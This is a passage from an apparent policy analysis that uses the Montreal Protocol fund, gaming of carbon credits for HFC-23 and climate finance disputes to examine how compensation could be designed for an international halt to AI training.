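Even with a standing list, the parties can disagree about which costs are eligible. When they negotiated the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the treaty, they bracketed the extra expense of importing alternatives in the text on eligible costs, marking it as an issue to resolve before adoption.

Article 5 of the Protocol states that developing countries' compliance will depend on rich countries delivering the promised finance and technology. Inadequate help doesn't automatically release a developing country from its obligations, but if the country has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because of it, it may notify the Secretariat. The parties must then decide at their next meeting what to do, and until they decide, nobody can start the treaty's non-compliance procedure against that country.

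Letting recipients keep producing when payment is late works tolerably well for refrigerants, since a few more months of production do limited harm. Under an AI halt, even a few hours of training on a large cluster would be unacceptable. A drafter who wanted to protect recipients from late payment would probably need a remedy that did not let anyone resume training.

### From application to payment

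A country begins with a country programme, which sets out how much of each chemical it uses and how it plans to stop. It then prepares project proposals with an agency such as the World Bank or the UN Development Programme. The Fund's secretariat checks the proposals and sends weak ones back before they reach the Executive Committee. The committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, although votes are rare.

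At its third meeting, the committee rejected every work programme the agencies had submitted, because the programmes were confusing and overlapped, according to DeSombre. In 1994, the parties decided that a country would lose its special treatment if it failed to report its baseline use within a year of the committee accepting its programme.

To control prices, the committee sets cost-effectiveness thresholds, which are ceilings on what it will pay per kilogram of chemical eliminated. The ceilings differ by industry and are higher for small firms. A simplified example with invented figures shows how the rules combine. A refrigerator factory uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year. It spends $900,000 on new equipment, including $100,000 for extra capacity that the switch doesn't require. During the transition period, its new refrigerant costs $300,000 more than CFCs would have.

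| Step | Amount |
|---|---:|
| New equipment needed for the switch | $800,000 |
| Extra running costs during the transition | $300,000 |
| Incremental cost | $1,100,000 |
| Ceiling at $10 per kilogram | $1,000,000 |
| Grant if foreigners own a quarter of the factory | $750,000 |

The owners need invoices, a record of how much CFC they bought and a price for the substitute, but they never have to prove what the factory earned or would have earned.

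In its early years the Fund mostly paid for individual projects. One factory could take the money and close while another expanded, so the Fund's committee began to require evidence that the country's total use would fall. It now mostly signs multi-year agreements, in which a government accepts a declining national limit and receives the money in instalments while auditors verify its consumption. For HCFCs, governments must wait until the last year of the plan to receive the final 10 percent of their funding for servicing refrigeration equipment. An AI fund that paid companies to close clusters would need a similar national check, because a state could otherwise collect money for closing one cluster while a second company built another.

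Payment by the kilogram suits small countries less well. Cuba and several island states complained in July 2026 that a country with few refrigerators still has to train technicians and run a licensing system, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026). The Fund already has separate funding brackets for such countries, but they consider the amounts too low. If a treaty halting AI training paid by the chip, states with few AI chips would face the same difficulty, because they would still have to find and inspect their hardware.

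### Cut-off dates and deductions

Paying to close factories gives people a reason to build them, so the fund's Executive Committee refused to pay for converting or closing any plant built after the summer of 1995. DeSombre calls this a somewhat radical move. The committee also banned new plants in developing countries from December 1995.

Later cut-off dates were sometimes more generous. For HCFCs, the committee chose 21 September 2007, the day the parties had agreed to phase those chemicals out faster, so that capacity built in response to the agreement would not qualify for payment. For HFCs, however, the parties agreed in October 2016 on a cut-off of 1 January 2020 for most developing countries and 2024 for a smaller group with later deadlines. That gave factory owners more than three years to add capacity that would still qualify. Carbon credit schemes have also had trouble with attempts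 to raise baselines to obtain payment.

A cut-off date is harder to set for AI because the hardware wears out so quickly. If a standby agreement used its signing date and was activated ten years later, almost every chip then in use would be too new to qualify, and companies would receive almost nothing. If it used the activation date, companies could buy hardware whenever activation looked likely and claim for it. A rolling rule might work better, such as covering only chips that had been running for at least a year when the halt began. To exploit this rule, a company would have to buy chips and run them for a year without knowing whether the agreement would be activated.

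The Fund also pays only for the share of a factory owned in developing countries, and it reduces grants to factories that export much of their output to developed countries. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel assumed that foreign ownership would lower the manufacturing grants for 2027–2029 by 15 percent, although it offered to revise that figure. Both deductions keep money meant for poorer countries from going to companies and customers in richer ones.

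These rules would matter more in AI. An American company's data centre in Malaysia would get nothing under the ownership rule. A Malaysian-owned data centre that rented its chips to American developers would look like an exporter and lose much of its grant, even though its owners might have no other customers for that much computing power.

### Paying producers to close

Most of the Fund's projects help factories that use the chemicals. Only a few developing countries made them on a large scale, and the agreements to close their plants are the nearest precedent for paying an AI developer to stop training. According to Tieszen, China accounted for 73 percent of the production that the Fund had agreed to eliminate in its main recipient countries, and India for 16 percent.

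In 1999 the Executive Committee agreed to pay China $150 million to end CFC production by 2010. China was then making roughly 45,000 tonnes a year, so the price was about $3.30 per kilogram of annual output. India accepted $82 million later that year for about 22,600 tonnes, or $3.60 a kilogram. The two prices are close, which suggests the first agreement was a reference for the second.

Each agreement set one sum for the whole industry and a production limit for each year until closure. The government decided how to divide the money among its producers. It could use the money to compensate them for lost profit, but the committee did not promise to cover each company's loss. The agreements provided no further money for workers' compensation, new technology or imported substitutes. They also ruled out later claims for HCFC plants that reused the old CFC equipment, so the Fund would not pay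 for that equipment twice.

The parties followed the same approach for HCFCs, on a longer schedule. In 2013 the committee agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end HCFC production for uses the treaty controls by 2030. China also had to retire idle capacity, because otherwise it could have closed working plants and started up idle ones. The money comes in stages. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel expects the third stage to cost $23.5 million in 2027–2029 and the same amount in 2030–2032.

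The Fund does not pay every producer to stop, though. China and India also make HFCs, but both already produce well below their coming limits, so the panel budgeted only for preparing production plans in 2027–2029, not for closing factories. When production falls without the Fund's help, the producer has no incremental cost to claim. Under such a rule, an AI developer whose models had stopped selling would also have no incremental cost to claim, however much it had spent on them.

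Under the CFC agreements, auditors visited the plants each year to compare output with the agreed limit, and the Executive Committee could order its own audits. China finished early and closed its last large CFC plants in 2007. But in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, had been rising for several years even though governments reported almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had found illegal production. Emissions fell after China tightened enforcement. EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* (2025) argues that the case revealed major gaps in the treaty's monitoring.

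The auditors had checked the plants they knew about. Those plants closed, but foam makers still wanted a cheap chemical, and somebody made it for them elsewhere. Scientists discovered this only by measuring the air. Observed emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, still exceed what countries report, and in November 2026 the parties asked their scientists for more analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat. AI training releases no distinctive gas that foreign scientists could measure. Paying the owners of declared clusters would therefore secure a halt only if inspectors could also find undeclared ones.

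Countries that exceed their limits risk losing money. In 2025 the parties went further and suspended trade in HCFCs with North Korea, which had repeatedly broken its limits, until it returns to compliance. EIA notes that the parties had never done this before.

### The total that the formula leaves open

The list of eligible costs and the rule for dividing the bill are permanent. Developed countries pay in proportion to the UN scale of assessments, which also sets their UN dues, and no country pays more than 22 percent. But the parties renegotiate the total every three years, in a process called replenishment.

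In May 2026, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. The parties then asked it, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Suggestions for additional analysis in a supplementary report on the MLF replenishment*, to recalculate using the actual costs of past projects. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the range had fallen only slightly, to between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, by the time governments met in Kigali in November.

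They settled on $695 million after talks that ran into the early hours of the final Saturday. According to the Ozone Secretariat, $360 million of this is new contributions and $335 million is carried over. The total is a little over half of the panel's lowest estimate and 28 percent below the previous budget of $965 million, which was the largest ever. New contributions fell 32 percent, from $525.6 million, and are the smallest in cash terms since the Fund's opening budget of $240 million.

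Much of the gap comes from how the panel calculated needs. Each country's HFC baseline is its average HFC use over three years plus 65 percent of its HCFC baseline, to leave room for switching from HCFCs to HFCs. If a country averaged 100 units of HFCs and had an HCFC baseline of 100, its HFC baseline is 165. A 10 percent cut lowers its limit to 148.5, so if it now uses 120, it already complies. But a calculation that starts from the baseline still includes the cost of cutting 16.5 units.

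The panel started from baselines, as its instructions required. At the July talks, Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States asked for estimates based on actual use instead, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that an American delegate called the panel's scenarios "maximalist". Some evidence supported these donors. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that developing countries' use of HFCs has been falling since 2023. The Fund had also approved only $174.5 million for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries, while the panel had put HFC needs for the next three years at $702 million or more. That gap is large even allowing for later stages, which require deeper cuts and will cost more.

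Some of the difference came from timing. The panel had two schedules for HFC spending, and the faster one added about $270 million to the bill for 2027–2029, mostly by bringing forward the second stage of plans that countries could instead begin in 2030. The panel had also assumed that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it by 2029. When Japan asked about this assumption, the panel conceded it was optimistic.

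Unspent money weakened the recipients' case further. In November 2025, American delegates argued that the last replenishment had been too high and that the committee would probably approve little more than half of it. That prediction seems to have been too pessimistic, but $335 million, about 35 percent of the budget, was still carried over. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon argued that the total should match the needs the panel had identified. Some developing countries also resisted any calculation based on their latest use. Demand for air conditioning is growing fast, so current use may be a poor guide to what a country will have to give up in ten years.

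So it is hard to tell how much of the gap is a real shortfall. If projects keep costing less than estimated and starting late, $695 million may be enough. If they don't, the committee will not have enough money to approve all the agreed incremental costs that developing countries were promised under the treaty. The formula sets which costs qualify and how donors share the bill, but recipients cannot use it to make donors contribute a particular total.

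The Fund can negotiate its total at each replenishment because phasing out a chemical takes decades, and a project that misses one replenishment can usually wait for the next. A halt to AI training would impose most of its losses at once. If the parties still had to negotiate the total after activation, they would lose much of the advantage of a pre-agreed formula. A standby agreement could fix a minimum total, or a price per chip, before anyone has to stop.

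### How far the precedent applies to AI

All the money that the Fund approved in its first 35 years would buy about 140,000 H100s at the price in the Scher draft, which is less than one and a half of the 100,000-chip clusters that a leading developer might own. Donors argued until the early hours over $360 million, and they would find an AI fund much harder to agree on, even if they had to pay only a fraction of the hardware's cost.

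The Fund was cheap mainly because substitutes existed. A factory that gave up CFCs could still sell refrigerators, so its loss was roughly the cost of switching. Some of the largest CFC makers developed the replacements, and DeSombre explains that DuPont and an American industry group came to support international limits. They expected stricter rules at home anyway and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones, while firms with substitutes to sell could gain new customers. A developer that stops training can keep selling its existing models but has no substitute for the next one, so its loss would fall under "enforced idleness" on the Fund's list of eligible costs.

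That entry could still be useful. If a cluster cost $3 billion, had lost half its value by activation and could earn two thirds as much as before by running old models, a simple version of the rule would pay $500 million. These figures are invented, and the share of earnings that survives would be open to dispute. But a claim of this kind is based on equipment that exists and does not require forecasting what future models would have earned.

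The Fund also had a convenient unit of measurement, the kilogram. A kilogram of a given CFC does the same damage wherever it is released, and customs officers can weigh it. Computing operations can be counted too, but their value changes as training methods improve, so a price per operation could be badly wrong a few years after it is agreed. A price per chip, adjusted for age and speed, comes closer to what the Fund does when it pays to close a plant.

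Another difference is that the leading producers in the 1980s were companies in rich countries, which converted without a grant from the Fund. The United States taxed CFCs, which encouraged its industry to switch. Copying the Fund exactly for AI would make the American government the largest contributor and give American AI companies nothing. Montreal therefore offers little evidence about compensating the leader in a technology. The exception is China, which had become the world's largest producer and consumer of ozone-depleting chemicals by 1996 and did receive money to close its plants. But its export markets were shrinking, and it was giving up products that rich countries had already stopped making for most uses, rather than a technology in which it hoped to lead the world.

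The treaty classes a developing country as a recipient if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person at some point before 1999. China qualified, and it remains a recipient despite having the world's second-largest economy. A standby agreement that named its payers and recipients at signing could likewise become outdated before anyone activated it. The agreement could instead define them by a test, such as national income or share of the world's AI chips, applied on the day the halt begins.

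## Measuring what a halted developer or state has lost

The parties have to agree that a halt should be compensated before anyone can calculate the amount. Many people would object to paying an AI company to give up something dangerous, and an old legal argument supports their objection.

### Whether stopping deserves payment

In the 1880s Kansas outlawed breweries, and the owner of one sued for compensation. The US Supreme Court rejected his claim in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), because a state may forbid uses of property that injure the community's health, morals or safety without paying the owner. Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Regulatory Takings*, describe how later scholars extended this reasoning. Joseph Sax argued that a government should pay when it acquires property for its own purposes, such as a road, but not when it stops one private party from harming others. Daniel Bromley thought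 compensation would merely reward owners for losing the ability to impose costs on other people. On this view, a developer whose next model might cause a catastrophe has no claim to compensation, because it never had a right to risk other people's lives.

The brewery comparison fits future models better than past spending. A company that bought chips in 2024 broke no law, and opinions about harm can change after people invest. Miceli and Segerson point out that people once treated wetlands as nuisances to remove and now protect them. But AI developers can't easily claim the risk surprised them. Scher and colleagues quote Altman, who in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

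American judges have reasoned that a rule restricting all owners about equally, such as zoning, requires no payment because each owner benefits from the limits on the neighbours. A halt would protect nearly everyone, but a few companies and states would bear most of the losses, so the same reasoning suggests that the rest of the world should help compensate them.

Payment can also simply buy consent. A state that can keep training may demand money whether or not it deserves any, as Ukraine did for its warheads. In *Transition Policy*, Kaplow (2003) sees two problems with buying off the opponents of a reform. Only politically influential losers are likely to be compensated, and groups that expect a payoff have more reason to lobby for privileges in the first place.

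If compensation is meant to buy a state's consent, the state's accounts hardly matter, because it will hold out for whatever the others are willing to give. If compensation is meant to share the cost of a halt fairly, someone has to measure actual losses. A drafter could reasonably offer to pay for equipment that owners bought before a halt was in prospect, but not for lost profits from models that the treaty bans as too dangerous. A leading state might refuse that offer, but the other parties could defend it to their taxpayers.

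### What each loss would take to prove

A claimant would struggle to invent a hardware purchase, because the seller also keeps a copy of the invoice, but the hardware's current value is more open to dispute. Suppose a company's chips cost $3 billion and are two years old. Their book value is $1.8 billion if the company spreads the cost evenly over five years, but $1 billion if it uses three. The company chooses the period, subject to its auditors, and a longer one would support a larger claim. Rental and second-hand prices come from outside the company, but the halt would change them, so the parties would need to record them before it starts.

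A halt may also force a developer to cancel contracts for chips, electricity and buildings. These contracts are harder to falsify because two parties sign them, but both parties may be willing to agree to a large cancellation penalty if a fund will cover it. The risk is greater in AI because some developers buy computing from their own investors. A penalty is also income for whoever receives it, so a fund that reimbursed a developer for a penalty paid to its landlord, and also paid the landlord for the lost rent, would pay for the same loss twice.

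Payroll records, which tax authorities can check, show what a company spends on researchers but not whether those researchers are idle. The company decides what they work on. When Anthropic delayed its training run, for example, it found safety work for more than 100 of its staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would restrict. A fund could directly support those who lose their jobs, without relying on their employers' claims.

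Most evidence of expected profit comes from the claimant. Forecasts that a company gave its board or lenders before anyone discussed compensation are more credible than those it prepares for a claim. Statements to shareholders are also useful, since a company that misleads investors risks a lawsuit. None of these records can show that a model would have sold if it had been trained.

Share prices are useful because outsiders set them and stock exchanges record them, but they start to move before the halt begins. Kaplow notes that an investment can gain or lose value whenever a reform becomes more or less likely, even if no law changes. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion without a halt and $40 billion with one. If investors think activation is 90 percent likely the night before, its shares are already down to $46 billion. When the halt is activated the next day, they fall by only $6 billion,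 although the halt has cost the owners $60 billion. Measuring from an earlier date would capture more of the loss, but also the effects of a rival's new model or of the incident that led to activation. The method doesn't work for a company without traded shares.

Much of the evidence about a state's strategic position is secret. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause, which is close to Finke's estimate. Nobody has a convincing way to turn those months into money. A government could try to prove a longer lead by revealing what its companies have not released, but doing so would give away part of the lead.

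### A hypothetical developer

The size of the loss depends heavily on how it is measured. A developer might own 100,000 AI chips that cost $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total. If a halt cuts their value by 30 percent because they can now only run existing models, the developer loses $0.9 billion. Cancelled contracts might cost it another $0.4 billion, bringing the total to $1.3 billion. The developer might also say that its next model would have earned a profit of $20 billion. If independent analysts put the chance of that at 25 percent, the expected value of the lost profit is $5 billion.

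| What the fund covers | Calculation | Claim |
|---|---|---:|
| Hardware and contracts | $0.9 billion + $0.4 billion | $1.3 billion |
| The same, plus profit weighted by its probability | $1.3 billion + 25% of $20 billion | $6.3 billion |
| The same, plus the full claimed profit | $1.3 billion + $20 billion | $21.3 billion |

The largest claim is 16 times the smallest, although the developer, its chips and the halt are the same in all three rows. The third row counts a hoped-for profit as if it were certain, and no fund should accept it. The second is more sensible in principle, but every percentage point of probability adds $200 million to the claim. If the developer's experts estimate 50 percent and the fund's experts estimate 5 percent, their totals are $11.3 billion and $2.3 billion, and no record can show which estimate is right.

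If a claim includes profit, the $20 billion must be what remains after paying for the chips, or the claim will be $3 billion too high. If the halt only delays that profit by two years, the developer's expected loss at a discount rate of 10 percent is about $0.9 billion rather than $5 billion. The profit figure also excludes the risk to everyone else. If the model had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $10 billion, twice the expected profit, and a developer that had to pay for it would have no profit to claim.

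The hardware figures are realistic for a single large cluster at the H100 price in the Scher draft. A company with a million H100s would lose about $9.4 billion at the same 30 percent rate. The claimed profit of $20 billion may be modest by the industry's standards, since it is less than 0.1 percent of the $30 trillion market that Anthropic advertised.

### How the promise of payment changes what people buy

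This section has so far treated the developer's purchases as fixed, but a company that expects compensation will buy more. Suppose a batch of chips returns 10 percent if there is no halt and loses 30 percent if there is one. At even odds, the buyer expects to lose 10 percent and should not buy. If a fund covers the whole loss, the buyer expects to gain 5 percent. Without cover, the purchase is worthwhile only if the chance of a halt is below 25 percent, but with full cover it remains worthwhile however likely the halt becomes, because the fund bears the loss.

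*The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) analysed this problem for land that a government may seize. If the decision to seize doesn't depend on how owners use their land, paying them nothing is efficient and full compensation is not. If owners' investments can influence the decision, neither rule is efficient in general. AI is closer to the second situation, because building larger clusters brings dangerous models sooner, which makes a halt more likely.

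Kaplow's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) extended the argument to almost every change in government policy. Companies already bear the risk that customers will lose interest or a storm will destroy a factory, and Kaplow argues that the risk of a new law is much the same. If a government may ban a product once it proves harmful, the prospect of an uncompensated loss gives producers a good reason to make less of it. Kaplow's 2003 paper adds that large companies with many shareholders can usually bear such risks without help. This is true of an American chip company whose investors also own shares in other industries, but less true of Taiwan, which cannot spread its economy across other countries in the same way.

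There are good reasons to promise some compensation. Blume and colleagues found that officials who ignore costs outside their own budgets may take those costs seriously only if they have to pay compensation. Refusing to pay can also encourage dangerous behaviour. Miceli and Segerson describe a forest owner who fells the trees early for fear that officials will declare the forest a protected habitat. A developer that expects an uncompensated halt would likewise have a reason to finish its largest training run before the halt begins.

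*Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* (Miceli, 2007) disputes the older warning that compensation leads to over-investment, finding that the compensation rule has no effect on how much landowners invest. But in the paper's model, landowners authorise how much land the government acquires. Chip owners would have no such control over whether a halt is activated, and foreign governments might pay much of the compensation, so the older warning seems more relevant to a halt.

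### Factories that made waste gas to earn credits

Carbon markets provide a well-documented case of owners creating a problem so that they could be paid to solve it. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) issued projects in developing countries one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that they kept out of the atmosphere. Polluters in richer countries bought the credits to meet their own emissions targets.

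Some of the largest projects burned HFC-23, the waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The CDM counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory that made 30 kilograms of the gas with each tonne of refrigerant could earn 351 credits by burning it. Burning that much gas cost roughly $30 once the factory had an incinerator, and the credits were worth about $3,500 at $10 each. The credits could bring in more than the refrigerant itself, which sold in China in 2008 for as little as 8,000 yuan a tonne, or about $1,200.

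The officials who wrote the rules had foreseen this and set two limits based on each factory's record from 2000 to 2004. One capped the refrigerant output eligible for credits at the factory's highest annual figure. The other capped the ratio of waste gas to refrigerant at the factory's lowest annual figure or 3 percent, whichever was lower.

*Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch to tighten the rules, tested these limits against the factories' own data, covering 19 projects and 163 monitoring reports. Eleven plants kept their waste ratio at or just above the level that earned the most credits, although ratios had varied far more before the scheme. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its annual limit, then cut back or shut down until the first day of the next crediting year.

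The most telling evidence came from two plants that made much less waste gas during periods when they had reached their limits early and could earn no more credits. *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, written by an expert panel for the UN climate body (UNFCCC), reports that one plant's waste gas averaged 1.1 percent of its refrigerant output over five months, while that output stayed in its usual range. The plant's lowest annual figure before the scheme was 1.64 percent.

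Two plants are a small sample, and the panel noted that the ratio also depends on the catalyst and on how hard a factory is running. But chance is unlikely to explain why eleven plants settled just above their own thresholds. The panel also counted twelve plants that stopped production when they reached their output limit. By then, these projects had received 52 percent of all the credits the CDM had issued. The CDM's board suspended the crediting method in 2010 (Carbon Market Watch 2011), and the European Union stopped companies from using the credits after April 2013.

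Some factories may also have inflated their baselines, the estimates of what they would have done without the scheme. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, explain that regulators announced the scheme in 2003 but counted output through 2004 when setting baselines. Earlier research by Michael Wara found evidence that plants raised their emissions before that period ended.

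Munnings and colleagues nevertheless think the scheme may have done little net damage. They compared the credits of 12 plants from 2006 to 2013 with three forecasts of what those plants would otherwise have emitted. In the middle forecast, the plants earned credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would never have released. But they also destroyed 5,941 tonnes without credit, because their baselines stayed flat while their output would have grown. One of the other forecasts gave 7,977 tonnes of net over-crediting, and the other gave 34,000 tonnes of net under-crediting. Even with years of data about an established industrial process, the researchers could not say with much confidence what the plants would have done, and anyone estimating the profits from an untrained AI model would know far less.

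### Why a payer may give in later

Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argues that better baselines would not have solved the whole problem. Calel models a company that first decides whether to build a polluting plant and a board that then decides whether to issue credits. The board would prefer that the company not build, and may announce that it will issue no credits. But once the plant exists, withholding credits would let the waste gas escape, so the board issues them. The company foresees this and builds. Repeating the game does not help in this model, because the company does best by building every time.

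The CDM was tougher than the model predicts, since it refused credits to HCFC-22 plants that were too new to have a three-year record. But the excluded plants presumably went on releasing the gas, because Munnings and colleagues knew of no factory in a developing country that had installed the incinerators without the credits. In a halt, the equivalent would be a government that built a large cluster after the cut-off date and offered to switch it off for money. The other parties could insist that a treaty member was already obliged to stop, but they might well pay a government outside the treaty, even if they had announced that they would not.

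### Limiting inflated claims

A drafter can try to prevent such behaviour with historical baselines, caps, partial cover or declared inventories, but the speed of change in AI creates problems for each of them.

Munnings and colleagues recommend that regulators avoid announcing a scheme while companies can still manipulate the baseline. States could hardly negotiate a standby agreement in secret, so a safe baseline would have to use data from before the talks, which would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, six months after the baseline date, a cluster could train a model that would have needed 1.7 times as much computing on that date. Compensation based on the old data would pay little to a company that had since taken the lead, and could pay one that had fallen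 behind for a position it no longer held.

Caps limit the damage from a bad baseline, and Russian factories show what can happen without them. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports on a study of four plants that received 54 million credits between them under a separate Kyoto scheme. Three had safeguards that the authorities later removed, and the fourth never had any. After one plant began claiming credits, its generation rate for sulphur hexafluoride, another greenhouse gas, rose from 2 percent to 16.9 percent. The CDM's caps prevented anything so extreme, but many factories treated them as production targets. A cap on payments for AI chips could have the same effect. A breakthrough could also make the cap too low within months, if the chips became so valuable that their owner would no longer stop for the capped amount.

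If a fund covers only half the loss in the chip example, the buyer's expected return at even odds is −2.5 percent, so the buyer still stays away. The purchase becomes profitable only if the fund covers more than two thirds of the loss. But that threshold depends on what the chips can earn. If better models raise the return without a halt from 10 to 30 percent, half cover gives the buyer an expected gain of 7.5 percent on a purchase that would only break even without cover. A share that deters speculation at first might therefore encourage it within months.

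The refrigerant factories also show how small the share may have to be. China taxed revenue from HFC-23 credits at 65 percent, and every eligible plant joined anyway. Carbon Market Watch proposed counting waste gas at only 0.2 percent of refrigerant output, well below the rate any plant had achieved, and calculated that burning the gas would still be profitable at $1 a credit. Such low payments could work because the gas was so cheap to burn. Stopping frontier training is expensive, so an offer low enough to discourage speculative buying may also be too low to persuade a leading state to stop.

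Kaplow's discussion of insurance suggests a way to weaken this trade-off. An insurer can base flood payments on how high the water rises instead of how much each house is damaged, so that owners gain nothing by having more to lose. A halt fund could pay each state a set amount for every month of the halt, whatever its companies had bought since the amount was set. But the amount would stay the same even if the state's real loss changed, and after a few months of fast progress it could be far too small.

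Under a declared inventory, owners would regularly report their chips, purchase prices and major contracts before a halt is activated. Scher and colleagues already propose requiring states to locate chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Compensation would give owners a reason to come forward, but also a reason to list broken or obsolete hardware, so inspectors would have to check that the chips both exist and work. Factory declarations are a poor substitute for such checks. In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) found that worldwide emissions of HFC-23 had risen after China and India began programmes to cut them in 2015.

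An inventory would also let a fund charge owners for their cover. Kaplow argues that insurance need not cause over-investment if the insurer can see the investment and set the premium accordingly. In the chip example, with a 50 percent chance of activation, a fair premium for full cover is 15 percent of the purchase price. That turns the insured buyer's expected gain of 5 percent into an expected loss of 10 percent, the same as with no compensation. But someone has to estimate the chance of activation and revise the premium whenever it changes. If the fund still charged for a 10 percent chance when buyers expected 50 percent, the premium would be only 3 percent, and buying chips would be profitable again.

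Even an accurate inventory is a poor measure of what the chips can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A comparable discovery shortly before activation could greatly increase what a developer stood to lose, even if it declared no more chips.

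## How the climate finance disputes bear on who pays and how much

Once someone has measured the losses from a halt, the parties still have to raise the money. Donors to the ozone fund divide the bill by a standing rule and set the total at each replenishment. In climate finance, governments agreed on a total in 2009 but have never agreed on what each of them owes.

### The $100 billion promise

At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and cope with a warmer climate. Grants and loans both counted, whether they came directly from governments or through development banks. Private money also counted if public money had drawn it in.

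Developed countries made the promise jointly, and no country had a share of its own. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which governments hold these talks, mentions "the importance of appropriate burden sharing" among developed countries, but those countries never agreed on percentages. The United States earned a little under half of the group's income, so a scale based on income would have assigned it roughly $45 billion a year. The most any American president promised was the $11.4 billion a year that Joe Biden offered in 2021. American money also reached developing countries through the World Bank and similar lenders, but not nearly enough to close the gap. Without a scale, nobody could show that the United States had broken the promise, and every other donor could blame a shortfall on the rest.

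The group missed its deadline, reaching only about $83 billion in 2020 by the count of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that tracks the goal. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) puts the total at $115.9 billion in 2022, the first year above the target, and $136.7 billion in 2024. The goal had no rule for dividing the money among recipients either. The OECD reports that support for low-income countries fell from $11.1 billion to $9.6 billion between 2022 and 2024, while the total grew.

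### What counts towards the total

Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, gets a much lower figure from the same records. *Rich countries exaggerating "true value" of climate finance by about $100 billion* estimates that the 2024 money was worth between $33 billion and $45 billion, at most a third of what governments reported. The main disagreement is about loans. *Climate Finance Short Changed* (2026), which explains Oxfam's method, does not dispute how the OECD added up the reports.

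Suppose a government lends $100 million for ten years at 2 percent interest to a country that would otherwise pay 5 percent. The OECD counts the full $100 million as climate finance. The borrower has to repay all of it, so its gain is the interest it saves, which has a present value of about $23 million. Oxfam counts something close to this gain, known as the grant equivalent. The choice of method greatly affects the total because loans made up almost 70 percent of climate finance in 2022, according to Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025).

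Both methods are defensible. The face value of a loan measures how much money it gives a country to invest, which matters for a project such as a solar farm. The grant equivalent measures how much better off the loan makes the country. Compensation for a halt should use the grant equivalent, because a developer with an idle $3 billion cluster would not recover its loss by borrowing $3 billion. If a treaty promised "support" without choosing a method, payers could report the face value of their loans while recipients objected that the grant equivalent was lower.

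A donor's contribution can also be counted in two ways. *Germany misses international climate finance target amid budget cuts* (Wettengel, 2026) reported in October that Germany had promised €6 billion from its federal budget for 2025 and gave €4.7 billion. The German government pointed out that its contribution came to almost €11 billion with mobilised funds and private investment included. Only the €4.7 billion can be compared with the original pledge, and the shortfall is clear because Germany had specified both an amount and a source. No single country's contribution could be checked this way against the joint $100 billion goal.

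An agreed formula can still leave the amount in dispute if its inputs are undefined. In 2025 governments agreed to triple finance for adaptation, meaning preparation for the effects of climate change, by 2035, but they did not state the baseline. Developing countries asked for $120 billion, three times an earlier target of $40 billion, but the agreement had not specified that target as the baseline. Hong (2026), in *Parties clash over adaptation finance re*, reports their complaint that they cannot plan around a goal with no baseline, path or means of tracking. A standby agreement that promised "half of each party's losses" would create the same dispute unless it also named the records and dates that determine those losses.

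### The $300 billion goal and the list from 1992

At the 2024 summit in Baku, governments set a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". The chair declared the decision adopted before India could object. India's delegate, Chandni Raina, then called it an optical illusion. India also objected to the distant deadline and to relying on money other than public funds from rich countries. Bolivia, Cuba and Nigeria protested too. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion a year. The decision mentions that figure only as an amount to work towards from all public and private sources, so no government owes any particular part of it.

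Whether $300 billion is enough depends on what one expects it to cover. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft declaration for this year's summit, put the needs that developing countries had costed in their climate plans at $455 billion to $584 billion a year. The goal would meet half to two thirds of that, but some of those projects could attract domestic or commercial money anyway. Finance grew by 3 percent in 2024, according to Abnett's *Wealthy countries' climate finance hit record high in 2024, OECD says* (2026), and would have to grow by about 7.4 percent a year from that level to reach $300 billion. The new goal is easier to meet in one respect, because it counts all the climate finance of the development banks, including the part that rests on developing countries' own capital.

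Negotiators in Baku argued almost as hard about who should pay as about how much. The 1992 convention lists the countries that must provide finance, and the list broadly matches the OECD's membership at the time. It includes Greece and Portugal but not China, Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Singapore. Developed countries argue that the list is out of date, since China now has the world's second-largest economy and the highest emissions. China replies that the listed countries caused most of the warming so far and are still much richer per person. The income argument does not apply to Qatar, whose income per person is higher than Germany's.

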